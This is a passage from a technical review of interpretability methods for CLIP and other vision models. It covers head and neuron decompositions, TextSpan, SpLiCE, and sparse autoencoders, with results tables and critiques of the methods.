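The supervised ViT-B beat CLIP on all three measures of interpretability. Plausibility scores differ less than scores on the other two measures, but their range is narrow, since even descriptions of the wrong latent average 0.19. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions, but their pointing scores are 8.3 points apart, about the same as the gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Learning from text therefore doesn't seem to determine the result.

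People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, although they agreed with one another least about these latents and were worst at pointing to them. This is a reason to be careful with studies in which researchers decide for themselves whether they understand the units they inspect.

How far CLIP trails in the pointing task depends heavily on how the heatmaps are made. The main analysis used RISE, which hides random parts of an image to estimate which parts matter. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC, the supervised ViT-B's lead over CLIP shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6, and CLIP overtook the smaller supervised model. They say the broad order of the models remained, which is fair overall, but most of the gap between CLIP and the ViT-B disappeared.

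However, CLIP's latents were less reproducible than ViT-B's. A second autoencoder trained from a different random start found close matches for 80.4% of ViT-B's latents but only 50.1% of CLIP's. On the matched latents alone, ViT-B's pointing score was 86.4 and CLIP's was 76.4.

### Small areas and broad categories

More capable models weren't reliably more or less interpretable. Interpretability had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy at classifying images, labelling their pixels or grouping parts of the same object, but it did correlate with two other properties.

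One is locality, or how much a latent's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on a heatmap *x* with *n* pixels as

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where the numerator compares the sum of the values with the length of the vector. With four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores about 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. A model's average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with its pointing score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a heatmap that covers only a beak gives people a definite thing to point at and name, while one that covers half the picture leaves them guessing.

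The other property is agreement with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. This agreement had correlations of about 0.85 with the three measures on one dataset of human judgements, but the correlations were lower and not statistically significant on a second dataset. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict interpretability.

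These correlations come from only six models. The paper calls them rank correlations, but six models without ties can't produce a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.99. At least some are therefore probably ordinary correlations, which one or two extreme models can strongly affect. The paper also reports at least 27 correlations, enough for one or two to reach significance by chance if they were independent. The locality result for plausibility is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the evidence for broad categories is weaker.

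The 2023 experiment found no such relation for single neurons. In its convolutional networks, neither the local contrast of a unit's activations nor how rarely the unit was active predicted people's scores. Both results can be right, because the 2023 experiment compared neurons and the other compared the averages of whole models. The tasks also differed, and seeing exactly where a feature is matters more for pointing than for choosing between two images. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored much higher than DINOv2 on pointing. This is only weak evidence that locality itself matters, because the two models also differ in other ways.

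### What tests on ImageNet can miss

Both human experiments that included CLIP used ImageNet images, as did the automated score. These images suit networks that learned ImageNet's classes, but they cover only part of what CLIP learned. ImageNet's labels mostly name animals, plants and objects. None name particular politicians, emotions or printed words, although some of the pictures include people and writing.

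Suppose a CLIP neuron responds to Donald Trump. The two-choice task would show participants the ImageNet images that activate it most, perhaps some men in suits, a flag and a red cap. Participants might see nothing in common and score the neuron as hard to understand, though pictures of Trump would have made its subject obvious. Networks trained on ImageNet are much less likely to have this problem, because their strongest examples come from the kind of images they were trained on.

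The 2026 comparison trained its autoencoders on ImageNet activations, took its test images from ImageNet, and used an ImageNet classifier to determine which latents were important. This selection gave 1,305 different latents for the supervised ViT-B (17% of its dictionary) but only 545 for CLIP (7%). The experiment therefore tested a smaller share of CLIP's dictionary than of the ViT-B's, and CLIP's dictionary was itself unlikely to include features such as brands or names because it was learned from ImageNet.

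The latents also came from the final patch tokens, which CLIP's image embedding doesn't use. A latent can therefore matter to the researchers' ImageNet classifier without directly affecting CLIP's own output. This makes the experiment less informative about CLIP's embedding, but it doesn't necessarily explain why the supervised models did better, since they may have the same limitation.

Using CLIP to score the descriptions is a smaller problem. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other image-text models, including SigLIP. Among the Base-size models, the supervised one came first and SigLIP last every time, even when SigLIP did the scoring. The other scoring models could share some of CLIP's errors, but the agreement measure, which doesn't use an image-text model, also put the supervised ViT-B well ahead of CLIP.

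## Splitting the image embedding into parts and naming them with text

To name a unit in most vision networks, someone has to look at the images that activate it. CLIP allows another method because researchers can compare any vector in its embedding space with any phrase. The vector can be a whole image embedding or just the small part that one attention head contributes.

The output of an image-only vision transformer such as DINOv2 is also a sum of parts, but those parts lie in a space that has no text embeddings. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* fits linear maps from the parts to CLIP's space so that they can be labeled with text. The labels then depend on CLIP as well as on the network under study.

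### The contribution of each head and patch

In a CLIP vision transformer, the image embedding is a sum of one vector for each head and each MLP, plus a starting vector. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split this sum further. A head updates the class token with a weighted average over all the tokens, so its output is also a sum, with one term per token. The contribution of token *i* through head *h* of layer ℓ is:

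$$c_{i,\ell,h}=\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\,P\,W^{\ell,h}z_i^{\ell-1}$$

Here *z* is the token's vector as it enters the layer, *W* is the head's fixed linear map, α is the attention weight that the class token gives to the token, and *P* is the map to the shared space. The formula leaves out the layer normalisations, which the researchers handle separately. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, so it produces 98,688 of these vectors per image.

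The dot product of the embedding with a text is the sum of the dot products of its parts with that text. In this invented example, two heads and three patches contribute to the score for "a brown dog":

| | Dog's face | Grass | Sky | Total for head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal head | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Colour head | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total for patch | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

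The row totals show which heads raise the score, and the column totals make a heatmap of the image. The split is exact, but by the late layers a token contains information from other patches, so a patch's total may partly reflect the rest of the image.

### Which layers contribute directly

Gandelsman and colleagues measured the importance of each part with mean ablation, which replaces a part's contribution with its average over many images and so removes the part's information about the particular image. They first ablated all the MLPs at once, in three OpenCLIP models trained on two billion LAION pairs.

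| Model | ImageNet accuracy | With MLP contributions averaged |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 76.3% |

They then averaged the attention contributions, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell sharply. In ViT-L/14, these four layers have 64 heads in total, and the rest of the study focuses on them.

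The MLPs and early layers still matter indirectly, because this ablation leaves their outputs available to later layers.

### Choosing phrases for a head

To describe a head, Gandelsman and colleagues collected the vectors it contributes for many images and a pool of 3,498 phrases, most of them generic image descriptions from ChatGPT. Their algorithm, TextSpan, repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the dot product of each phrase with the head's vector for every image.
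2. Choose the phrase whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove that phrase's direction from all the head's vectors and all the other phrases.

The third step prevents the algorithm from choosing a string of near-synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), and the pool has three phrases:

| Phrase | Direction | Variance, first round | Variance, second round |
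|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 4.00 | already chosen |
| "crimson" | (0.96, 0.28) | 3.71 | 0.02 |
| "at night" | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

"Crimson" ranks just behind "red" in the first round, but removing the "red" direction also removes almost all of "crimson", so TextSpan selects "at night" next.

The researchers ran TextSpan on the 64 late heads of ViT-L/14. These are some of the heads with the clearest themes:

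| Head | Theme | Some of its top five phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 10" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
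| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

The counting head's phrases include both numbers of people and written numerals, much as multimodal neurons respond to both pictures and writing. The researchers also searched for similar images using one head's vectors at a time. A picture's nearest neighbours were images of black-and-white objects when they used a colour head, and images with two objects when they used a counting head.

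The pool of phrases may make some heads look more specialised than they are. After seeing early results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more phrases of the kinds they had noticed, including colours and letters. A head that responds both to colour and to something missing from the pool would then be described only by colours. But the letter heads have some independent support. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Basile and colleagues that also found letter-reading heads in late layers.

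To check how much the phrases capture, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that lies along its chosen phrases and replaced everything else with its average. With 60 phrases per head, accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. Each head in ViT-L/14 passes on only 64 numbers, so its output varies in about 64 dimensions and almost any 60 directions would preserve most of it, although the paper presents the result as a reduction from 768 numbers to 60. The comparison with random directions is more informative, because the phrases did better than an equal number of random directions at every size tested, from 10 to 60.

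### Removing location heads and finding objects

If the labels are right, removing the location heads should make CLIP rely less on backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Models often mistake a landbird over water for a waterbird. The researchers chose the location heads by reading their phrases, then replaced those heads' contributions with their averages. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads and took the best of five attempts. The table gives accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

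| Heads averaged | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L/14, the best random choice of heads raised accuracy by 10 points, so an improvement doesn't by itself show that the labels are right. The location heads did 15 points better than that, which supports their labels. The change also lowered accuracy where the background had been helping. ViT-H/14's accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, although its overall accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.1%.

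Gandelsman and colleagues used the patch totals for segmentation. They made a heatmap for each image's class name and labelled every pixel above a threshold as part of the object. On 4,276 ImageNet images, this method labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods. Tokens in late layers therefore still contribute mostly to descriptions of what is at their own position, despite the mixing. Heatmaps for single heads fit this too. For one location head, the phrase "Photo taken in Paris, France" got its score mainly from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

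### How a neuron acts through later heads

An MLP neuron's direct contribution to the embedding depends only on its activation at the class token, and the MLPs' direct contributions are nearly the same for every image. Switching a neuron off is not very informative either, because other neurons often carry the same information and later layers compensate.

In their 2024 study, Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated what a neuron contributes through the attention heads after it. The neuron writes a multiple of a fixed vector *w* to each token. A later head moves some of this to the class token, in proportion to its attention weight. Adding up all such routes gives the neuron's second-order effect on image *I*:

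$$\phi_n^{\ell}(I)=\sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}\big)\big(P\,W^{\ell',h}w\big)$$

Here *p* is the neuron's activation at token *i*. The first bracket depends on the image, and the second is a fixed vector for each neuron-head pair.

The researchers compared this with the indirect effect, which they measured by replacing the neurons' activations with averages and letting the rest of the network respond. In layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, they did each for all the neurons at once:

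| Effect | ImageNet accuracy after averaging | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Removing only some of the neurons' routes to the output does more damage than replacing their activations altogether, because later layers can adjust when the activations change. The second-order calculation subtracts the neurons' contributions from a finished sum, so nothing can adjust. It is a good measure of what a neuron adds to the output, but it overstates what the network would lose without that neuron.

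Experiments suggest that each neuron matters on only a few images. Replacing a neuron's second-order effect with its average on all images except those where the effect was largest made little difference to accuracy, while doing so on just the 100 images where it was largest caused a significant drop. A single direction accounts for less than half of the variance in a neuron's effect, but replacing each neuron's effect with a multiple of that direction also hardly changed accuracy.

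To describe the direction in words, the researchers used orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the text that best matches the direction, then the text that best matches the part of the direction not yet matched, and so on, adjusting all the weights after each choice. The weights can be negative. One neuron's description combines falling snowflakes and extreme weather with a negative weight on a bucket at a construction site, which is hard to interpret as anything the neuron detects.

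If one neuron writes towards two unrelated concepts, as the lists of words suggest, adding the second to a picture should push CLIP towards the first. To test this, Gandelsman and colleagues took the neurons that most distinguish a pair of classes, collected the words with the largest weights in their descriptions, and had a language model and an image generator make pictures containing these things. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 for pictures based on random neurons and 3.3 for pictures based on words whose embeddings best separate the classes. For the other four pairs of classes, the success rate was only 5% to 8%, but always higher than for the alternatives. The descriptions therefore contain some information about what makes CLIP confuse classes, though most of the pictures based on them didn't cause the intended mistake.

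### Pairs of neurons and heads in the ResNets

The CLIP ResNets use attention pooling, so Bu and Gandelsman could write the image embedding as a sum with one term for each pair of a last-layer neuron and a pooling head. Each pair's term lies along a fixed direction. RN50x16 has 3,072 such neurons and 48 heads, which makes 147,456 pairs.

A small share of the neuron-head pairs accounts for most of the model's ImageNet accuracy. When Bu and Gandelsman kept the 20% of pairs with the largest contributions and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons. Some advantage is inevitable because any selection of neurons is also a selection of pairs, but the size of this one suggests that most neurons affect the embedding mainly through certain heads.

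Neuron-head pairs can also separate parts of a neuron's meaning. Bu and Gandelsman looked at six randomly chosen neurons and found pairs with narrower themes for each one. One neuron's top images showed routers, but the words for it were "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond". For its pairing with head 35, the top word was "routers". Consistent pairs, meaning those with similar top images, far outnumbered consistent neurons, but there were also far more pairs in total.

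To segment images, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation map by a heatmap for its paired head. On PASCAL Context, a dataset with many object classes, the average overlap with the correct regions was 26.2%, compared with 24.7% for the heads alone and 16.5% for the neurons alone. This beat earlier methods for CLIP ResNets, although the best method for a vision transformer scored 40.1%. The 26.2% result used the 20,000 pairs closest to each class name. Using only the closest 100 gave 20.0%, so the segmentation is not evidence that a handful of pairs represent a class.

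### SpLiCE: an image as a short list of words

While TextSpan describes a head across many images, *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole embedding of a single image. The method needs only the final embedding, so it works with any encoder architecture.

They built a vocabulary from the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in LAION-400M captions, after removing near-duplicates. Because of the modality gap, they subtracted the mean image embedding from each image and the mean vocabulary embedding from each word, then rescaled the results to length 1. If *z* is the adjusted image embedding and the columns of *C* are the adjusted word embeddings, SpLiCE finds the weights *w* that minimise:

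$$\|Cw-z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1,\qquad w\ge 0$$

The first term makes the weighted sum of words close to the image. The second penalises the total weight, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. If the word vectors were at right angles, each weight would be the word's similarity to the image minus λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.25, a similarity of 0.6 for "dog" would give a weight of 0.35, 0.4 for "beach" would give 0.15, and 0.2 for "sunny" would give 0. Real word vectors overlap, so "dog" and "puppy" would account for some of the same part of the image embedding, and a larger weight on one would reduce the weight needed on the other.

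Bhalla and colleagues don't allow negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Allowing them made the sum slightly closer to the embedding, but the words matched human captions less well.

The method assumes that CLIP's embedding of an image is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the concepts in it. To test this, the researchers placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the combined image's embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. For ImageNet pictures, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a simple average. The cosine similarity between the sum and the real embedding was 0.76, so the sum approximates the embedding but misses a considerable part of it.

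To measure what the short lists preserve, Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt each embedding from its words and used it for zero-shot classification with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32:

| Dataset | Original embedding | Rebuilt from 20 to 35 words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 (objects) | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% |

With 512 words, SpLiCE matched the original accuracy on ImageNet, but the embedding has only 512 dimensions, so a list that long barely simplifies it. Short lists did worse on ImageNet, where many classes are species whose names are longer than two words. Adding the class names to the vocabulary helped significantly.

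The rebuilt embeddings worked well for classifying images, but they often weren't much closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the missing part to "noise" unrelated to the image's meaning. Some of it may be noise, but their classification tests can't distinguish noise from visual information that isn't needed to predict the class labels, such as an object's position.

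The word lists can reveal patterns in a dataset. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, one common concept was "lilac flowers", and the researchers checked the validation pictures and confirmed that nearly half contained purple flowers. Changing the weights in the lists also allows some editing of the embedding. On photographs of faces, setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero reduced accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. Some information about glasses must have remained under other words.

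In a user study, participants rated SpLiCE's explanations of 20 images as more relevant to the image and more informative than those from two other methods. The model had classified all 20 images correctly, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations help people notice mistakes.

### Where text labels fall short

All of these methods return words, even when the words fit badly. TextSpan's top phrases for one head in layer 21 were about dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues give three possible explanations for such heads: they may have no coherent role, the pool of candidate phrases may lack the right one, or several heads may have a clear role only together. We can't tell from the lists which explanation is correct.

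Even when the right phrase is available, the text encoder may not place it near the right direction. For example, the direction of the neuron-head pair that responds to butterflies on clothing was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", and none of the words Bu and Gandelsman report for the pair concern clothes. They found the narrower meaning by looking at images, with ChatGPT's help.

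The decompositions also treat attention weights as fixed. The second-order formula includes what a head takes from a neuron's output, but not how the neuron affects where the head attends. This omission is serious for the register neurons that Jiang and colleagues studied, because moving their activity moves the class token's attention. A description based on what such a neuron adds to the embedding would miss its most important known effect.

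A feature with no short name in the vocabulary can appear only as a mixture of other words or not at all. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary of text embeddings with methods that learn their dictionary from the model's own activations and can find a direction without first having a name for it.

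## Sparse autoencoders: looking for units that are not neurons

Like SpLiCE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a vector as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary, but it learns the dictionary from the network's activations instead of taking it from text. If neurons have several meanings because of superposition, an SAE might find units that each have only one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

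An SAE is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of latents *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction in the activation space, and the matching latent gives the amount of that direction in the sum. The offsets *b* and *c* are learned too. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the length of *x*. For example, an SAE with an expansion factor of 8 has 6,144 latents for ViT-L/14's embedding of 768 numbers.

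Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' total activation, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

As in SpLiCE, the penalty sets most of the entries to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse.

Suppose dogs add a multiple of (2, 1) to the activations of two neurons, and cars add a multiple of (1, 2). Both neurons then respond to both things. An encoder can separate them by computing (2*n*₁ − *n*₂)/3 for dogs and (2*n*₂ − *n*₁)/3 for cars:

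| Photograph | Neurons | Dog latent | Car latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (6, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Car | (3, 6) | 0 | 3 |
| Dog beside a car | (9, 9) | 3 | 3 |

An SAE could also rebuild all three photographs perfectly by giving each neuron its own latent, so reconstruction error alone can't select the more meaningful dictionary. The penalty can, because with every direction scaled to length 1, the photograph of the dog needs a total activation of 6.7 with a dog latent and 9 with one latent per neuron. The length has to be controlled because, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) points out, an SAE could otherwise keep the penalty small by combining tiny activations with long decoder vectors.

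The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. If a feature has a strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss (1 − *z*)² + 0.2*z* is lowest at *z* = 0.9. A top-k SAE avoids this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero. But it allows the same number of latents for a blank wall as for a crowded street. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead of to each image, so some images can use more latents than others.

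Sparsity can also produce latents with odd exceptions. An SAE can represent a picture of a poodle with fewer active latents if its "poodle" latent includes everything poodles share with other dogs, because the "dog" latent can then stay inactive. The "dog" latent comes to mean "dog, unless it's a poodle". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrates this in a toy model, where an ordinary SAE's general latents stayed inactive whenever their more specific ones were active. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, is trained to reconstruct the activations from the first few latents alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on. This discourages such exceptions because the general latents have to reconstruct the activations without the more specific ones.

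### Monosemanticity scores

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how similar the images are that activate a unit. They compared images by the cosine similarity *s* of their DINOv2 embeddings, and gave more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. If *a*ₙ is the unit's activation for image *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

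$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

(The published formula divides by the number of image pairs instead. That would put any rarely active latent near 0, which doesn't fit the published scores or the description of the measure as a weighted average.) For example, a set of four pictures might contain two parrots with a similarity of 0.8, plus a telephone and a ruler that each have a similarity of 0 to every other picture. A unit active only on the parrots scores 0.8, while one equally active on all four pictures scores 0.8/6, or about 0.13.

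Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet activations from ViT-L/14, in its 336-pixel version, with about 20 active latents per image. These are the results for Matryoshka SAEs on the final embedding:

| Units | Number | Best score | Average score | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding coordinates | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Latents, expansion factor 1 | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
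| Latents, expansion factor 4 | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| Latents, expansion factor 16 | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% |
| Latents, expansion factor 64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

About 90% of latents scored higher than the coordinates even when there were as many coordinates as latents, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more units. Stricter sparsity, with one active latent per image instead of 50, also raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.37, but it lowered the variance reproduced from 74.9% to 31.3%.

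A perfect score can be easy to reach, because a latent in a very large dictionary may be active on only a handful of test images, and two near-copies of one photograph would be enough to score 1.00. The average score is a better guide, and it is far below 1.00.

The comparison also puts neurons at a disadvantage. An embedding coordinate takes both positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an ordinary image falls near the middle of the range and almost every pair of images contributes to the score. The score then approaches the average similarity of two random images, whatever the coordinate's most activating images show. This seems to have happened, because the coordinates' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Pach and colleagues also compared latents only with coordinates of the embedding and the residual stream, not with MLP neurons or ResNet channels, which are more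 likely to have single meanings. This may be why Zimmermann and colleagues, who used only the most and least activating images, found no systematic advantage for latents.

A study with 71 people compared the score with human judgement. In each of 1,000 questions, participants saw the 16 strongest images for two units and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was above 90% when the scores differed by more than 0.5, but only 66% to 71% when they differed by 0.1 to 0.3. The average latent scores about 0.2 higher than the average coordinate, so the typical advantage is noticeable to people but modest.

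The score also depends on how DINOv2 measures image similarity, so it may undervalue multimodal units, as Zimmermann and colleagues' automated test may. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP's ViT-B instead, the latents still scored higher, with averages of up to 0.62 on the final embedding against 0.48 for the coordinates.

They also used iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, to test whether a Matryoshka SAE's nested groups resemble a human classification. They matched the group sizes to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. Latents in the last group were the most specific on average, and their average score was 0.24, compared with 0.06 in the first group. However, the second group's latents were less specific than the first's.

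### How many latents an image needs

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses a different nesting. For each image, the SAE ranks the latents by activation, rebuilds the embedding from the top 64, the top 128 and so on, and adds up the errors. A "reverse weighted" version gives more weight to the errors from reconstructions that use fewer latents. After training, the SAE has no fixed limit on how many latents it can use.

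They trained several SAEs with 6,144 latents on ViT-L/14's embeddings of images from Conceptual Captions 3M and tested them on ImageNet. The last column of the table below shows how often a linear classifier assigned the same class to the rebuilt embedding as to the original. The numbers of active latents are calculated from the published percentages of zeros.

| SAE | Active latents per image | Variance lost | Same answer |
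|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.003 | 2,160 | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| Top-k, *k* = 64 | 310 | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| Top-k, *k* = 256 | 610 | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Hierarchical, reverse weighted | 1,050 | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Hierarchical, equal weights | 1,550 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

(The top-k rows exceed their own limits, presumably because the test left out the top-k step.)

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that their method best balances sparsity and accuracy. It clearly improves on the L1 penalty, but its advantage over top-k with *k* = 256 is less clear. The top-k SAE preserved the classifier's answers equally well with far fewer active latents, although it left nearly 5% of its dictionary unused in training.

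The hierarchical SAE with reverse weighting sets 83% of its latents to zero, but the other 1,050 make a complete description of an image longer than its embedding, which has 768 numbers. The description could still be easier to understand if each latent had a clear meaning, but few latents have a name that passes strict tests.

To name the latents, the researchers compared each one's decoder direction with the text embeddings of common words. A word qualified as a name if its cosine similarity was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the next-best word, and each latent could have only one name. Of the 6,144 latents, 140 received names, including "smile", "trio", "ireland" and "germany". With top-k and *k* = 64, 238 did, and with the weakest L1 penalty, only eight did. These counts probably underestimate how many latents people could understand. The vocabulary includes "blue", "blau" and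 "bleu", so even a perfect latent for blue could go unnamed because its second-best word matches almost as well as its best.

### Latents for images and latents for text

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that although CLIP's images and texts share an embedding space, a single latent is rarely active for both, such as for photographs of dogs and captions about them. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from MS-COCO, for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. For each latent, they divided its average activation on images by the sum of its averages on images and texts. Most latents scored close to 1 (only images) or 0 (only texts) in all four models. The pattern was even stronger when they gave more weight to the most active latents.

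This result is consistent with the existence of multimodal neurons, which are in the image encoder and respond to pictures of written words, because the texts in this experiment went through the text encoder.

The latents' directions are less divided between images and texts than their activations are. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each latent's direction to classify embeddings as images or texts. For many latents, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A latent can be active for only one kind of input even when its direction barely separates the two, because the SAE sets values below a threshold to zero. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, and pictures of surfboards typically reach 0.6 while captions about surfboards reach 0.4, the latent will be active only for the pictures.

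The modality gap may contribute to this result. Before training, Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the texts, which removes the offset between the two clusters. The images that most activated their "smile" latent showed smiling faces, and the texts that most activated it included captions such as "portrait of a smiling boy". So whether a latent responds to both images and texts may depend partly on how researchers prepare the embeddings.

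If images and texts mostly use different latents, CLIP must match them through pairs of latents with similar directions. Let an image have latents *z*ᵢ, let a text have latents *z*′ⱼ, and let *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ be their directions. The dot product of the rebuilt embeddings is:

$$\hat{x}\cdot\hat{y}=\sum_i\sum_j z_i\,z'_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Papadimitriou and colleagues average each term over true image-text pairs and call the result the "bridge score". A high score means two latents are often active together and point in similar directions, so they contribute a lot to the match. For example, an image latent for surfboards had high scores with a group of text latents for related descriptions.

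### Latents throughout the network

Most SAE studies of vision transformers look only at late layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream. They then rated whether each of 640 visualisations per layer was interpretable ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), without knowing whether it showed a latent or a neuron. Sixteen people without expertise in the field also took part, and both groups rated latents clearly higher than neurons at every layer.

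This is better evidence than the monosemanticity score because people judged the units directly, without knowing which kind they were seeing. But they rated only whether a unit seemed to have a meaning, not whether someone could predict its response to a new image.

Latents were easier to interpret in the early and late layers than in the middle. Some of those that were hard to interpret responded to abstract properties, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. Early latents could look meaningless until the researchers showed the exact patch that activated them. One detected L-shaped corners, but only those that fitted inside a single patch.

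The researchers also described 200 latents per layer in each model, or 6,600 in total. In the supervised model, early latents mostly represented colours and lines, and later ones represented objects and their parts. Some latents detected curves at different angles, like the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1. Others responded to a position in the image, such as a particular row or column of patches.

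The "residual replacement model" of the title connects these latents across layers. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each latent affects those in the next layer, then keeps the most important latents as a "circuit" for a given answer. Faithfulness measures how much of the correct class's score the circuit preserves, relative to an empty circuit. If the full network gives a score of 10, an empty circuit gives 2 and the chosen circuit gives 8.4, faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 80%. The table shows faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet images.

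| Circuit made of | Supervised model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

CLIP came last with both neurons and latents, and its neurons did especially badly. If CLIP's neurons were unusually self-contained, one would expect the opposite, although the experiment tests how compactly a few units account for an answer, not whether people understand them. Estimation errors may also explain part of the gap between the models. A correction for noisy gradients raised CLIP's result for latents by 30 points and the supervised model's by 20, so the remaining errors could affect CLIP more.

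### Do the latents belong to CLIP or to the autoencoder?

An SAE is a second trained network, and it can introduce structure of its own. One sign is that two training runs on the same activations produce different dictionaries. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents on SigLIP 2, changing only the random starting point. When they matched the latents of each pair of runs as closely as possible, the matched directions had an average similarity of only 0.16. However, the 512 latents that accounted for about 99% of the total activation had a similarity of 0.92.

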